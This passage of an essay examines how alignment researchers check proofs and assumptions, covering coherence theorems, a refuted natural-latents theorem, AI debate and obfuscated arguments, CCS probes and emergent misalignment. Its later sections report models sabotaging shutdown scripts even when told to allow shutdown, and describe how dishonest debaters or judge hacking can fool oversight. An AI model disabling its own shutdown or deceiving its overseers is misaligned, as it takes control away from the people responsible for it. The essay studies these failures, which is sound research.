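One reason for the delay is that writers cited the theorems as a group. Yudkowsky explained the idea with simple examples, then told readers that the professional versions had names such as Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem, and that their proofs were difficult. Commenters could check the examples, which were mostly sound, but to check the general claim they would have had to guess which theorem was supposed to support it.

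The vagueness also made the claim hard to attack. During LessWrong's Review of 2019's posts, Wentworth noted that one of the top comments on Yudkowsky's essay argued that two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms were unrealistic. He replied that people who had heard only of that theorem often misunderstood what the debate was about, and that the main coherence theorems were others, such as the complete class theorem and Savage's. But both of those also assume Completeness, so switching to them did not remove the difficulty. In the same review, Wentworth called the market example a "red flag" for the known theorems and guessed that the real one had yet to be discovered.

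Completeness is also easy to miss in the mathematics. Shah showed this with a small theorem, which he offered to Thornley as proof that coherence theorems exist. He described an agent by a function that gives, for every pair of possible worlds, the amount of money it would pay to move from one to the other. He then proved that if nobody can pump money out of this agent, its preferences contain no cycle of three worlds. As Shah pointed out, the setup already assumes Completeness, because the function gives a number for every pair. An author who starts from a utility function or a list of prices makes the same assumption without needing to mention it.

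Finally, the critics mostly attacked a later step in the argument. Shah's 2018 post disputed the inference from coherence to dangerous, goal-directed AI, but its description of coherence arguments included the claim that anyone who departs from expected utility must be executing a dominated strategy. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah's conclusion but described the arguments similarly. Thornley quoted both in his appendix. Shah and Grace disagreed about what followed from the theorems, so neither needed to check the theorems themselves.

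Shah said something similar in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. He did not know the formal statements of the other coherence theorems, but was about 98% confident that none of them would change his objection. He was probably right, since his objection was that an AI need not have the relevant preferences at all. The philosophers who worked on Completeness did know the statements, but they published in their own journals. In June 2024, sixteen months after Thornley's post, a LessWrong user published another with the title *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*

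## Checking proofs

Alignment writers misreported the coherence theorems for years, and a reader who wanted to check them first had to work out which theorems they were. A proof published in full is easier to check because the statement, assumptions and steps are all in one place. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) contains such a proof, and about two months after it was published, two readers showed in a comment that the theorem was false.

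### The theorem and its proof

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. It is redundant over two observations if either one reveals as much about it as both together. *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper, gives the example of a bike's colour in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of the bike. They study such variables to find out when one agent's concepts are sure to translate into another's, for instance a person's into an AI's.

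Redundancy is usually only approximate, so the theorem needs a measure of error. Suppose someone knows the second observation, X₂, and then learns the first, X₁. If the latent variable Λ is perfectly redundant, X₁ tells her nothing more about it. The error is the amount that X₁ does tell her, on average. Wentworth and Lorell measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

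where P is the probability she gives to each value of Λ after seeing both observations and Q is the probability she gave it after seeing one. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and it can be very large when Q gives a tiny probability to something that P makes likely. There is a second error for someone who starts with X₁ and then learns X₂.

Resampling discards the true value of Λ and draws a new value, Λ′, using only the probabilities that X₂ gives. This removes one of the two errors, because X₁ then provides no information about Λ′ beyond what X₂ provides. The theorem stated that if both errors for Λ are at most ε, the remaining error for Λ′ is at most 9ε. This is plausible, because if X₁ and X₂ contain nearly the same information about Λ, it should hardly matter which one is used to redraw it.

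The proof had three steps:

1. *Shrink the errors.* Keep Λ with a small probability z, and otherwise replace it with a constant that carries no information. This multiplies every error by z. Any counterexample could therefore be shrunk until its errors were tiny, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. *Replace the divergence with a distance.* When P and Q are close, the KL divergence is approximately 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², which is twice the squared Hellinger distance. This is an ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of square roots.
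3. *Add up the distances.* Three short hops lead from the probabilities of Λ given X₂ to those of Λ′ given X₁. Each hop has a length of at most √ε in suitable units, so the whole path is at most 3√ε long, and squaring this gives 9ε.

The authors expected to remove one hop, which would lower the bound to 4ε. They had also searched numerically for the worst case, and the largest error they reported for Λ′ was about four times the sum of the two original errors, or roughly 8ε. Their search therefore seemed to confirm the theorem.

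### Why shrinking the errors does not help

Jeremy Gillen reported the mistake in a comment on behalf of himself and Alfred Harwood. The approximation in step 2 is good when the *ratio* of P(x) to Q(x) is close to 1 for every outcome, but the shrinking in step 1 makes the *difference* between them small and can leave the ratio unchanged.

Gillen illustrated this with a two-outcome example, in which outcome 0 has probability zp under P and zq under Q. For small z, the KL divergence is about z(p ln(p/q) − p + q), while the approximation gives about 2z(√p − √q)². With p = 1 and q = 0.0001, the KL divergence is about 8.21z and the approximation gives about 1.96z.

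| z | KL divergence | Approximation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.826 | 0.201 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0822 | 0.0197 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000821 | 0.000196 | 4.2 |

Both columns shrink together, so the approximation never improves. The approximation would have been fine at q = 0.9, where the two formulas differ by less than 2%. As q approaches zero, the true divergence grows without limit, while the approximation never exceeds 2z.

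Gillen had made this point with a Taylor expansion, in which the third-order term stays constant as z shrinks. The authors first replied that this was "not obviously a fatal flaw", because the expansion multiplies that term by P(x), which goes to zero. The product does go to zero, but the second-order term shrinks equally fast, so the third-order term never becomes negligible relative to it. In their next update, the authors agreed that the approximation needs a ratio near 1 and that their construction does not provide one.

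A made-up case shows that the theorem itself is false, which the bad approximation alone would not prove. Two lights are both on half the time. The rest of the time, light 1 is off and light 2 is on only with a small probability q. When both lights are on, a hidden flag equals 1 with a small probability z. Otherwise it equals 0.

Someone who knows whether light 1 is on learns nothing about the flag from light 2, so one of the original errors is zero. Someone who knows that light 2 is on learns a little about the flag from light 1 in the rare case when light 1 is off, so the corresponding error is about zq/2.

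Suppose we now redraw the flag using light 2 alone. The new flag can equal 1 when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. Someone who sees only that light 1 is off thinks the new flag equals 1 with probability about zq, which rises to about z once she sees that light 2 is on. These are the probabilities in Gillen's example with p = 1. The remaining error is about (zq/2) ln(1/q), which is larger than the original error by a factor of ln(1/q).

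| Chance q that light 2 is on when light 1 is off | New error divided by the larger original error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 |

The theorem's limit of 9 fails, and so would any larger fixed limit. With q at 1 in 10,000, the approximation in step 2 would give a factor of about 2. The theorem also assumed that every combination of values has a positive probability, but replacing the zeros here with small enough positive numbers makes the change in the results as small as we like.

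### How the commenters found it

Gillen and Harwood, who were working at the research group Dovetail, had taken up the subject to practise the proofs. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), they recall that they had hoped to win a bounty for a related theorem, but Wentworth and Lorell published a proof just before they started. They decided to work through that proof and tighten its bound. It took them about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to understand and verify it.

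Reading the proof did not reveal the flaw. Gillen wrote that they had gone through the proof carefully and "felt confident of every step" by the time they looked for numerical support for a smaller constant, which they wanted before trying to prove one. Their program found a case in which the new error was more than ten times the larger original error. Gillen was sure this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in his code before he began to doubt the theorem.

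Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases, in which nearly all the probability fell on one outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. This was reasonable, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and so stores 1 − 10⁻²⁰ as exactly 1. In the two-outcome example with z = 10⁻²⁰, a program using this arithmetic would lose the contribution of the likely outcome and report 9.21z instead of 8.21z. A large ratio between two such tiny numbers could easily be an artefact of rounding.

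Gillen and Harwood settled the matter with SymPy, a Python library that can manipulate formulas exactly and evaluate them to many more digits. Their comment linked to the code. The authors ran it, changed its settings, and found larger and larger violations of the bound, using probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. Gillen then posted another counterexample in which the ratio goes to infinity, which ruled out a looser bound of the same kind. He warned that SymPy sometimes dropped precision without notice, which had caused errors in a few of his results.

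Sharing the code also made it easy to resolve a smaller disagreement. The notebook gave a ratio of 9.77 for one example, but the authors got about 3.4. Gillen explained that he had divided by the largest of the original errors, while they had divided by the sum.

Another commenter came close to finding the problem by reading the proof. They distrusted step 1, which felt "like magic" to them, but accepted the rest. An author replied by explaining how they had thought of the step. The commenter was suspicious of the right part of the proof, although step 1 is correct and the mistake is using it to justify step 2. A reader with the same suspicion could find the mistake by putting the shrunken probabilities into both formulas and comparing the results.

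The record of this error is unusually clear by the standards used for the other cases. The commenters raised the error and settled the question with a counterexample, and the authors accepted the correction in their replies. This took about two months from publication, although the commenters' own work took only a few days. They succeeded because they recalculated the result as well as reading the argument, and kept going when the first explanation for a strange number was a bug.

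### What relied on the theorem

By 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had used the resampling theorem in a more ambitious proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. A natural latent is redundant over the observations and also mediates between them. Mediation means that once the latent is known, one observation gives no further information about the other.

The bias of a coin is an approximate natural latent over two batches of 1,000 flips, because either batch gives about the same estimate of the bias, and anyone who knew the bias would learn nothing about one batch from the other. It is a *stochastic* natural latent, because you can't tell the exact bias from either batch. Whether the coin favours heads is nearly a *deterministic* one, because you can almost always tell from either batch.

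The proof was meant to show that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. This mattered because deterministic latents give much cleaner guarantees about translating concepts. Resampling was the first of the proof's two key ideas. In April the authors had offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and the August post closed it. They wrote that they expected to build nearly all their later work on the result.

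The first readers raised no objections. One congratulated the authors on meaningful progress, and another wrote a summary for a friend after reading only the section that recapped the problem. A third had tried several ways to shorten the argument, without success, and concluded that one should test ideas before trying to prove them. The flaw was in a separate post, so a reader could have followed every step of this one and still missed it.

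The paper came next. An earlier version had used stochastic latents, which the authors thought gave weaker guarantees and required an ugly caveat on the whole argument. The September 2025 version switched to deterministic latents, and the authors explained on LessWrong that the new proof let them do so "without sacrificing generality". They later added "UPDATE: Nope" after that sentence. The paper's theorems do not use resampling, so they still hold for deterministic latents, but the authors had lost their reason to think that the switch excluded nothing important.

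They also corrected the post with the larger proof, adding a note at the top. But in August 2026 *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which contains the mistake, still had no warning at the top. Someone who follows a link to it and doesn't read the comments will find a false theorem with a proof that looks complete.

### What the authors and others repaired

In a series of updates beneath Gillen's comment, Wentworth and Lorell at one point estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, and considered measuring errors differently. Gillen and Harwood doubted that a different measure was necessary. They had spent much of a week looking for a counterexample to the larger claim without finding one, and the best deterministic latent had always had less than about twice the error of the best stochastic one.

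A correct theorem close to the false one soon followed, proved after some exchanges with a language model. In it, the true joint probabilities are changed so that Λ depends on one observation alone, and the result is then changed so that Λ depends on the other alone. The KL divergence from the original probabilities to the final ones is at most the sum of the two original errors. The lights don't refute this version, because a flag of 1 while light 1 is off never occurs in the original probabilities. That combination therefore adds nothing to the divergence, which is only zq/2. The false theorem measured the error from the resampled probabilities, in which the combination does occur.

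On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a repair of resampling itself, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average instead of with each other. The average is always at least half of P, so a tiny Q cannot produce a huge logarithm. In the two-outcome example with p = 1, the divergence never exceeds about 0.35z, however small q is. Under this measure, resampling approximately preserves both mediation and redundancy, though the original statement about KL divergence is still false.

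The larger claim took longer. Harwood showed that two simple deterministic variables always put an upper limit on the error. The first copies one observation, and its error is the uncertainty that remains about that observation once the other is known. The second is a constant, and its error is the information the two observations share. For two fair coins that agree 90% of the time, the copy has an error of 0.47 bits and the constant has an error of 0.53. If they agree 80% of the time, the constant is better, at 0.28 bits against 0.72. Gillen's numerical results for one family of distributions followed this pattern closely. But proving the claim also required showing that no stochastic latent could do very much better.

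Lorell published a proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. It keeps the KL measure, as Gillen and Harwood had expected, and bounds the total deterministic error by 1,771 times the total stochastic error. Other contributors later reduced the constant to 698 and then 96. Numerical work suggests the true value is near 2. The proof is too messy to read, and Lorell didn't try to explain it in prose. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a formal proof.

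Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended, so commenters took up that question. One commenter had written a formal version of the same conjecture before Lorell's post, without using AI, and connected the new proof to it. This was another way of recomputing, since it tested the new statement against an independently written one.

A different participant wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic variable would have to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Another user, who admitted that the subject was too difficult for him, posted a counterexample from the language model Claude. It uses the two coins that agree 90% of the time, and a latent that reveals the first coin 1% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The latent's redundancy error is about 0.0047 bits. A constant no longer mediates well enough, and among the deterministic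 variables that do, a copy of one coin has the smallest redundancy error, 0.47 bits, which is a hundred times as large. The ratio grows without limit as the coin is revealed less often. The participant who had wanted the stronger theorem agreed that this version was false, and was already looking at a weaker one.

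## Checking assumptions about how people and models behave

Lean could check every step of Lorell's proof because the theorem was about probabilities. An argument that a safety method will work usually also assumes that people or AI systems will behave in a certain way, which a proof-checker cannot confirm.

A reader can often find a hidden empirical assumption of this kind from the text alone, by asking at each step who has to do what for the step to be true. But you have to observe the people or models involved to learn whether they do it and how often they fail. The proposal AI safety via debate illustrates the difference. Its inventors proved a theorem about it and published their doubts, and two of them later helped test it on people.

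### The debate proposal

People train many AI systems by rating their answers, which stops working when the answers are too difficult for the raters to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most useful true information. Training rewards each system only for winning. In its announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI said it believed something like this could eventually help train systems for tasks far beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences.

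In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate narrows the question to the point on which they disagree, so the judge doesn't have to consider everything that matters about holidays. A debater who expects an opponent to expose any flaw has a reason to avoid flawed answers.

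The theorem replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm. It states that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes shows how this works:

1. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion.
2. She then gives the number in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total.
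3. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. Bob says which, and Alice splits that half in the same way.
4. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The judge has done 30 additions and one test, and Alice loses if she lied at the start. But this requires Bob to pick the half with the wrong count every time. Suppose Alice's total is one too high, and Bob knows this but can't count the primes in any half himself. If he guesses, he has about one chance in a billion of reaching the number she lied about. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

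Irving and colleagues acknowledged the gap between the theorem and real debates. They wrote that the whole approach rested on one claim, "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that whether this was true in any particular setting was an empirical question. They worried, among other things, that judges might believe whatever they already wanted to believe, that judges might not be able to follow a debate about unfamiliar concepts, and that no practical system could play perfectly. They also noted that a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other could not refute.

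Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then chose between the two digits.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Accuracy after a debate |
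|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

Part of the gain comes from the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten, but the honest program won far more than half of the debates. The programs searched 10,000 possible continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so they came close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes. "AI safety via debate" also reports an informal game in which human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. In both games the honest player could see the whole picture, and therefore where the lie was. Neither game tested what happens when a debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake.

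Commenters on LessWrong raised this possibility by reading the proposal. One pointed out that Alice could run a large calculation that Bob had not run, then lie about the result, which Bob could not check during the debate. Another argued that an honest debater with limited time will overstate some points by accident, and that her opponent can spend all his time looking for the worst one. Christiano replied that he was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix the second problem. Nobody in the exchange could say how often either problem would occur.

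### Trying the game with people

In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes, Christiano and Irving began using people in place of the AI systems. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means the rules allowed. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

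The early debates were free-form conversations, and they failed even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Judges hired online did worse, partly because some were inattentive. The team then began accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out anyone who could have solved the problem without the debate.

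*Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano posted in December 2020, lists the tricks that worked for dishonest debaters and the rule the team added against each.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Evaded questions and drew attention away from weak points | Both debaters state separate claims and objections, and each round goes into one disputed claim |
| Made only true claims that together gave a false impression | A debater may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
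| Used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returned to the same question until the debate ran out of time | A debater pays part of his score to choose the next claim |
| Overstated his confidence | The score depends on the probabilities that the debaters gave |

The ambiguity rule addresses the error that readers look for when they fix one meaning for a word. Suppose a debater says there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four. He argues that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If his opponent attacks the first claim, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If she attacks the second, he lists 5 and 7. Each claim is true on one meaning of "between", and the judge sees only the claim under attack.

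Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when he made the claims. The copy doesn't know which claim she will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says that "between 5 and 10" includes 5 and that the other range does too, she can show that he counted 5 twice. If its answers vary, she can quote the contradiction. Saving such a copy of an AI system is easy.

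Human debaters have no copies, so the team suggested using a teammate who had left the room before the debate developed. If the challenger's own teammate could tell the two answers apart, the challenger would win outright. A commenter pointed out that a team expecting to lose should always make this challenge, because a blind guess is right half the time. Another agreed that this was a fatal flaw. The team had not yet tried the rule, and the commenters found the problem by working out a losing player's best move.

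The scoring rule also fixes a problem that can be worked out on paper. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score instead penalizes each debater by minus the natural logarithm of the probability he gave the actual outcome. The honest debater's average penalty is then 0.098 and the dishonest one's is 0.184, because the dishonest debater is penalized heavily in the 2% of cases where the claim is false. Training a system to minimize this penalty no longer teaches it to exaggerate.

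### Flaws that neither debater can find

One trick survived every change to the debate rules. Barnes met an early form of it while playing both sides of a debate about whether one pipe would squirt water farther than another. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure the conclusion was wrong, because it seemed to permit a perpetual motion machine, but could not say which step was mistaken. Under the rules at the time, an argument stood unless the opponent showed a flaw in it.

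Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a few false steps, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the honest debater's own argument is long, the dishonest one can say the same about it, and the judge has no good way to tell the two situations apart.

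They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but a quick test proves that it has some. Asked whether it has any prime factors (other than itself), the honest debater presents the test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
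2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two claims look equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but she would have to be able to factor the number to know reliably which one to attack. If she picks one, he splits that range in two and makes a claim about each half. If this goes on until there are a million ranges, at most two of them contain a factor, so a random choice has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of exposing him. Meanwhile, he can say that the proof behind her test also has a mistake, and that he doesn't know where.

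Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The proof behind the test is much easier to check than a search for factors, and an honest debater could probably convince the judge of that. One commenter asked why the judge could not verify every step of the honest argument. This is a fair objection to the example, but it is weaker against the general method Barnes and Christiano describe, in which the two arguments need not look different.

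The method works in formal logic. Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater has to defend it. He picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and the honest debater does not know which. He then defends A the same way, using another such statement, B, and defends "if A, then F" using a third, C, which gives him four claims.

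| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A", then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

In every case exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An honest debater who can't tell which claim is false finds it about one time in a thousand. A judge who checked claims at random would have to check 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would pass every check, so the judge learns almost nothing from a single successful check about whether the argument is honest.

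The physics debates showed that this does not require symbols. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They looked for a feature that would distinguish these arguments from honest ones. Length did not distinguish them, because an honest argument for one problem already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge also could not demand that a debater present the reasoning that had convinced him. Experts often reach an answer through intuitions and shortcuts, and an honest expert has to replace these with a longer argument when the judge does not share them.

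Small errors in judgement also mattered more in long arguments. In the honest arguments, the two sides' final claims sometimes differed by as little as 100% versus 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

### What the experiments added to an old objection

Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, that debate might fail when finding the best move takes more computing power than any debater has. The problem they presented as new was that a dishonest debater could often create such a case on purpose, in ordinary language, and that the result was hard to distinguish from honest play. Debate can still be useful if it fails on a few questions, but a trick that works on most questions is much more serious.

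"Often" was an impression, not a measured rate. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Barnes said the difficulty had been in the original paper and that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can construct these arguments. The team had written several, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could probably get good at it. She did not think other people should necessarily be convinced. A commenter on *Debate update* had asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and the answer was that it had not done so systematically.

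The authors' own view changed more clearly. In the update, Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope that clever debaters could guide a judge through small parts of an argument too large for anyone to write out overly optimistic. They now thought that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what can be verified with that same power. Christiano was an author of the 2018 paper, so this counts as acceptance by one of the people who made the claim, about two and a half years after its publication. Nobody has settled how large the problem is for trained AI systems.

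Commenters on the update suggested repairs. One proposed that each debater write out a full argument in advance and let the opponent quote any passage that lacked support. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out, which loses most of the theorem's promised benefit. Another proposed a second debate about whether the long argument was of the suspicious kind. Barnes called that the obvious next step but doubted it would work, because a physicist who has solved many problems may feel that an approach will get messy and still be unable to persuade a judge who has solved none. Both exchanges took reading and thought, and they showed in a few sentences why easy fixes would not work.

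Later work has mostly been theoretical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, connects the problem to new models of debate in complexity theory. In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments as something debate needs. A month later, *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposed a protocol meant to solve the problem.

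### Judges who could not use the arguments

The obfuscated arguments problem concerns debaters who cannot find a flaw. A separate assumption is that a judge who sees both arguments will recognise the better one. Sam Bowman's group at New York University tested a simple version of this assumption, and *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) describes the test.

The group used multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, which take about 20 minutes to read. Skilled people with good incentives wrote arguments for and against each answer and pointed to key quotations in the text. Other people then answered under a time limit too short for reading the whole text. People who read without a time limit get about 90% of these questions right, so the time-limited readers had a lot of room to improve if they could use the arguments well.

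People were as inaccurate with the arguments as without them, although the quotations helped a little. Bowman called this a very slight update towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. Each side had only one turn, so nobody could reply to a misleading argument.

Commenters on the result suggested trying longer debates next. Barnes guessed that Bowman's debates had been too short. She said that her own attempts at debating questions about long texts had failed for another reason. Human debaters often could not point to the words that had given them the impression that a passage implied something. Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle the questions, and said that he would change his mind significantly about debate if they could not.

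Another reader objected that if several answers had high-quality arguments, perhaps the questions were bad. Bowman had data showing that people with time to read the text agreed on the right answer. In most cases one of the arguments was quite misleading, and readers under time pressure couldn't tell which.

The group then ran a second study in which each side also gave a counterargument, and the result was negative again. This tests Barnes's and Christiano's guess only weakly, since they probably had in mind far more than two turns. Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate, though not on this task or with discussions this short. The commenters had identified what the first study lacked, but finding out whether it would help required running longer debates.

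Debates between trained models can test both assumptions at larger scale, but may bring out new ways to fool a judge. The title of a July 2026 research update reports that training on debate games made models' proposals more accurate "alongside Judge Hacking".

### What a probe finds inside a model

The next assumption was about models, and part of it could be checked on paper. Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model "knows" without relying on what it says or on human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations for both versions and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity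 small:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

The method assumes that a probe with these properties will have found the truth. But a probe can also have them by tracking any other yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". Suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the word is there, and the reverse when it isn't. A reader can check in a minute that both terms are then exactly zero, even though the output doesn't depend on the correct answer.

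Burns had recognised a form of this difficulty in a LessWrong post about the method, where he discussed whether a probe might find what a person would say instead of what the model believes. He argued that a model would have only a few such truth-like features. The formula does not show which of them a real probe will find, since that depends on which features are prominent in the model's activations.

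About a year after the original paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proved that arbitrary features satisfy the method's conditions. The researchers also added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each question, and probes often learned to detect which word was there and ignored the answer. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, probes could learn to predict her opinion.

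The group included Rohin Shah, whose objection to the "emergence" of learning algorithms also came from asking what a result would look like if the exciting explanation were false. The experiments show that the probe can end up detecting a prominent distraction. The researchers planted the distractions, so the results don't show how often this happens with ordinary questions.

### Why a model prevents its own shutdown

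In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation, which assumes a motive for the models' behavior. The prompt also told the models to complete the problems, so a model that thought the problems mattered more might block the shutdown without caring about its own survival. A reader could see this conflict between finishing the problems and shutting down in the prompt. Palisade had partly anticipated it by adding an instruction to allow shutdown, but did not specify which instruction took priority.

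Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's setting and found that the model treated finishing the problems as its main goal. When they changed the prompt to say that complying with shutdown came first, even if problems remained, Gemini stopped resisting. The same wording eliminated the resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

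This experiment appeared as a forum post within weeks of the original, so the forum hosted a test as well as an objection. The result is strong evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour in that setting, but it doesn't show that every model will comply when the instructions are clear. In a larger study later that year, Palisade reported that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. There is also a practical worry that a user who writes an ordinary, slightly ambiguous prompt may still get a model that disables its off switch to finish a task.

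### A result that few researchers expected

Sometimes people leave an assumption unstated because they take it for granted. For example, they might expect further training on a narrow task to change mainly how a model does that task. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that this expectation can be badly wrong. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

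In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and it mattered whether the examples showed an assistant harming a user without the user's knowledge.

Hindsight makes such a result look more predictable than it was. To guard against this, the team surveyed researchers before publishing, asking them to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. Their ratings are better evidence than people's recollections afterwards, but they measure surprise rather than the ability to forecast. Predicting the result from the training data alone would have been harder than rating it on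 a list.

People rarely wrote down the assumption that narrow training has narrow effects, so commenters had little to object to, and it is hard to say which thread could have caught it earlier. Even a commenter who suspected it was false could not have worked out from any post that the rate would be near 20% rather than near zero, or that it would depend on the purpose of the code.

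## What votes, agreement and silence in a thread are evidence of

In 2024, a reader could have concluded from the lack of objections that it was safe to assume narrow training has narrow effects. Readers of most threads are in a similar position. They see an argument that some people have upvoted, and no comment pointing out an error. How much this should reassure them depends mainly on how likely it is that someone would have pointed out an error if there were one.

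### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose that 30 of every 100 posts contain a serious error, and that commenters catch 60% of those errors. They miss 12, so 12 flawed posts have clean threads, in which nobody has raised an error. If nobody objects to the 70 sound posts, there are 82 clean threads, and a post with a clean thread has a 12 in 82 chance of being flawed, or about 15%, half the original 30%. If commenters catch only 10% of the errors, 27 of the 97 clean threads belong to flawed posts, or about 28%.

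| Share of such errors that commenters would catch | Chance that a post with a clean thread is flawed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

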